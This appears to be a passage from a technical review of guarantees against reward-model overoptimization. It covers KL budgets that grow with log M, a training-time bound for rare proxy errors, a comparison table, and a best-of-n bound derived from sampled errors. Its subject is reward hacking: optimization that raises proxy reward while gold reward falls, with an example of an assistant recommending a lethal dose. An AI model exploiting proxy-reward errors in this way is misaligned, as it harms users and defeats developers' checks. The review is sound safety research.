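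Once K passes about log(pM), the data can't support any further gain, so Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the budget in step with log M. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the data support a budget of about 13 nats and a gain of at most 5.2σ. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats to the budget and 8% to the maximum gain.

They also prove that some combinations of dataset, base policy and proxy come within a constant factor of this ceiling, even with noisy labels. But the ceiling doesn't show that any particular proxy is adequate. The proxies in their proof are ideal, because they score each response by its expected gold reward given the data. With such a proxy, the average gold gain equals the proxy gain, so the theory doesn't explain why gold reward falls in real experiments. Rewards in their model are also independent, so a developer who learns that one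 response is good can't infer anything about similar responses. Real reward models depend on this kind of generalization.

Their experiment used datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the 70-billion-parameter gold model. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's highest gold gain across all values of n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M.

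The slow growth is therefore well supported, at least in this setting, though its exact form is less certain. The results were similar when the team reweighted the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But the team used a model as the gold standard and didn't train any policies, leaving tests with people and with trained policies to future work.

Some of the growth may have come from the variety of prompts, because the team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The recommended budget is harder to judge, because best-of-8,192 uses only about 8 nats, while the formula suggests about 13 for the largest dataset if p is close to 1.

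### Errors that training hardly ever meets

Shang and colleagues prove a guarantee for reinforcement learning that allows very large errors, as long as they are rare. Suppose the proxy and gold rewards agree except on a set of responses with a total initial probability of p. Train one policy on each reward from the same starting point. Throughout a training time T, the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses differ by at most ε, provided

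p ≤ 2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

Δ is the largest error, and B is the length of the longest feature vector, the list of numbers that represents a response. T is roughly the number of training steps multiplied by the step size.

The guarantee works because a response affects the policy in proportion to its probability. A rare error therefore has almost no influence at first. But that influence can grow exponentially, so the error's allowed probability shrinks exponentially with training time.

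Suppose B = 1, rewards run from −1 to 1, and the developer wants the two policies to stay within 1% of each other. If the errors can be as large as possible, p must be below about 1 in 2 million for T = 1 and 1 in 50 billion for T = 2. Even very simple learning takes longer. A policy that starts by choosing equally between a response worth 1 and a response worth −1 needs a T of about 3.3 to choose the better one 90% of the time. The allowed probability is then below 1 in 10^16, which no feasible sample could confirm. Somewhat more common errors may also be harmless, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

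The proxy also has to be exactly right about all other responses. A reward model that favors length is slightly wrong about nearly every answer, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Shang and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis simplifies real training by considering a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network. Their harm-aware accuracy, which uses the same theory, predicted training results only weakly.

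### A limit on the optimizer and an assumption about the rest

| Result | Limit on the optimizer | Assumption about untested responses | Can a developer check the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | χ² from the base policy | They contain no errors that would noticeably lower r | Partly, because a sample can miss rare errors |
| Huang and colleagues | Coverage, or a penalty on large probability ratios | They contain no errors that would noticeably raise ε² | Partly, for the same reason |
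| Kwa and colleagues | KL penalty | Errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward | No, although capping the reward prevents extreme scores |
| Aouad and colleagues | KL budget of about log(pM) | Gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve | The shape can be checked, but independence is unrealistic |
| Shang and colleagues | Training time | The proxy is wrong only about extremely improbable responses | No |

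Apart from the result by Shang and colleagues, these guarantees concern average reward, so an AI medical assistant with such a guarantee could still recommend a lethal dose once in 10,000 answers.

A developer can get a guarantee that is easier to check by using a weak optimizer and keeping both rewards between 0 and 1. Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as before. If e is the average size of the proxy's error on the base policy's responses, it follows that

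gold gain ≥ proxy gain − (n − 1) × e

Because no error can exceed 1, rare errors that the sample misses can add only a little to e. With 3,000 independent gold labels, the developer can be 95% confident that e is at most 0.022 above the sample average, whatever the distribution of the errors. If the sample average is 0.028, this upper bound on e is 0.05. With proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, best-of-4 then has a proxy gain of 0.30 and a guaranteed gold gain of 0.15. The guaranteed gain falls to 0.04 at n = 8 and reaches zero at n = 9. To certify a stronger optimizer with this proxy, the developer would have to assume something about where its errors lie.
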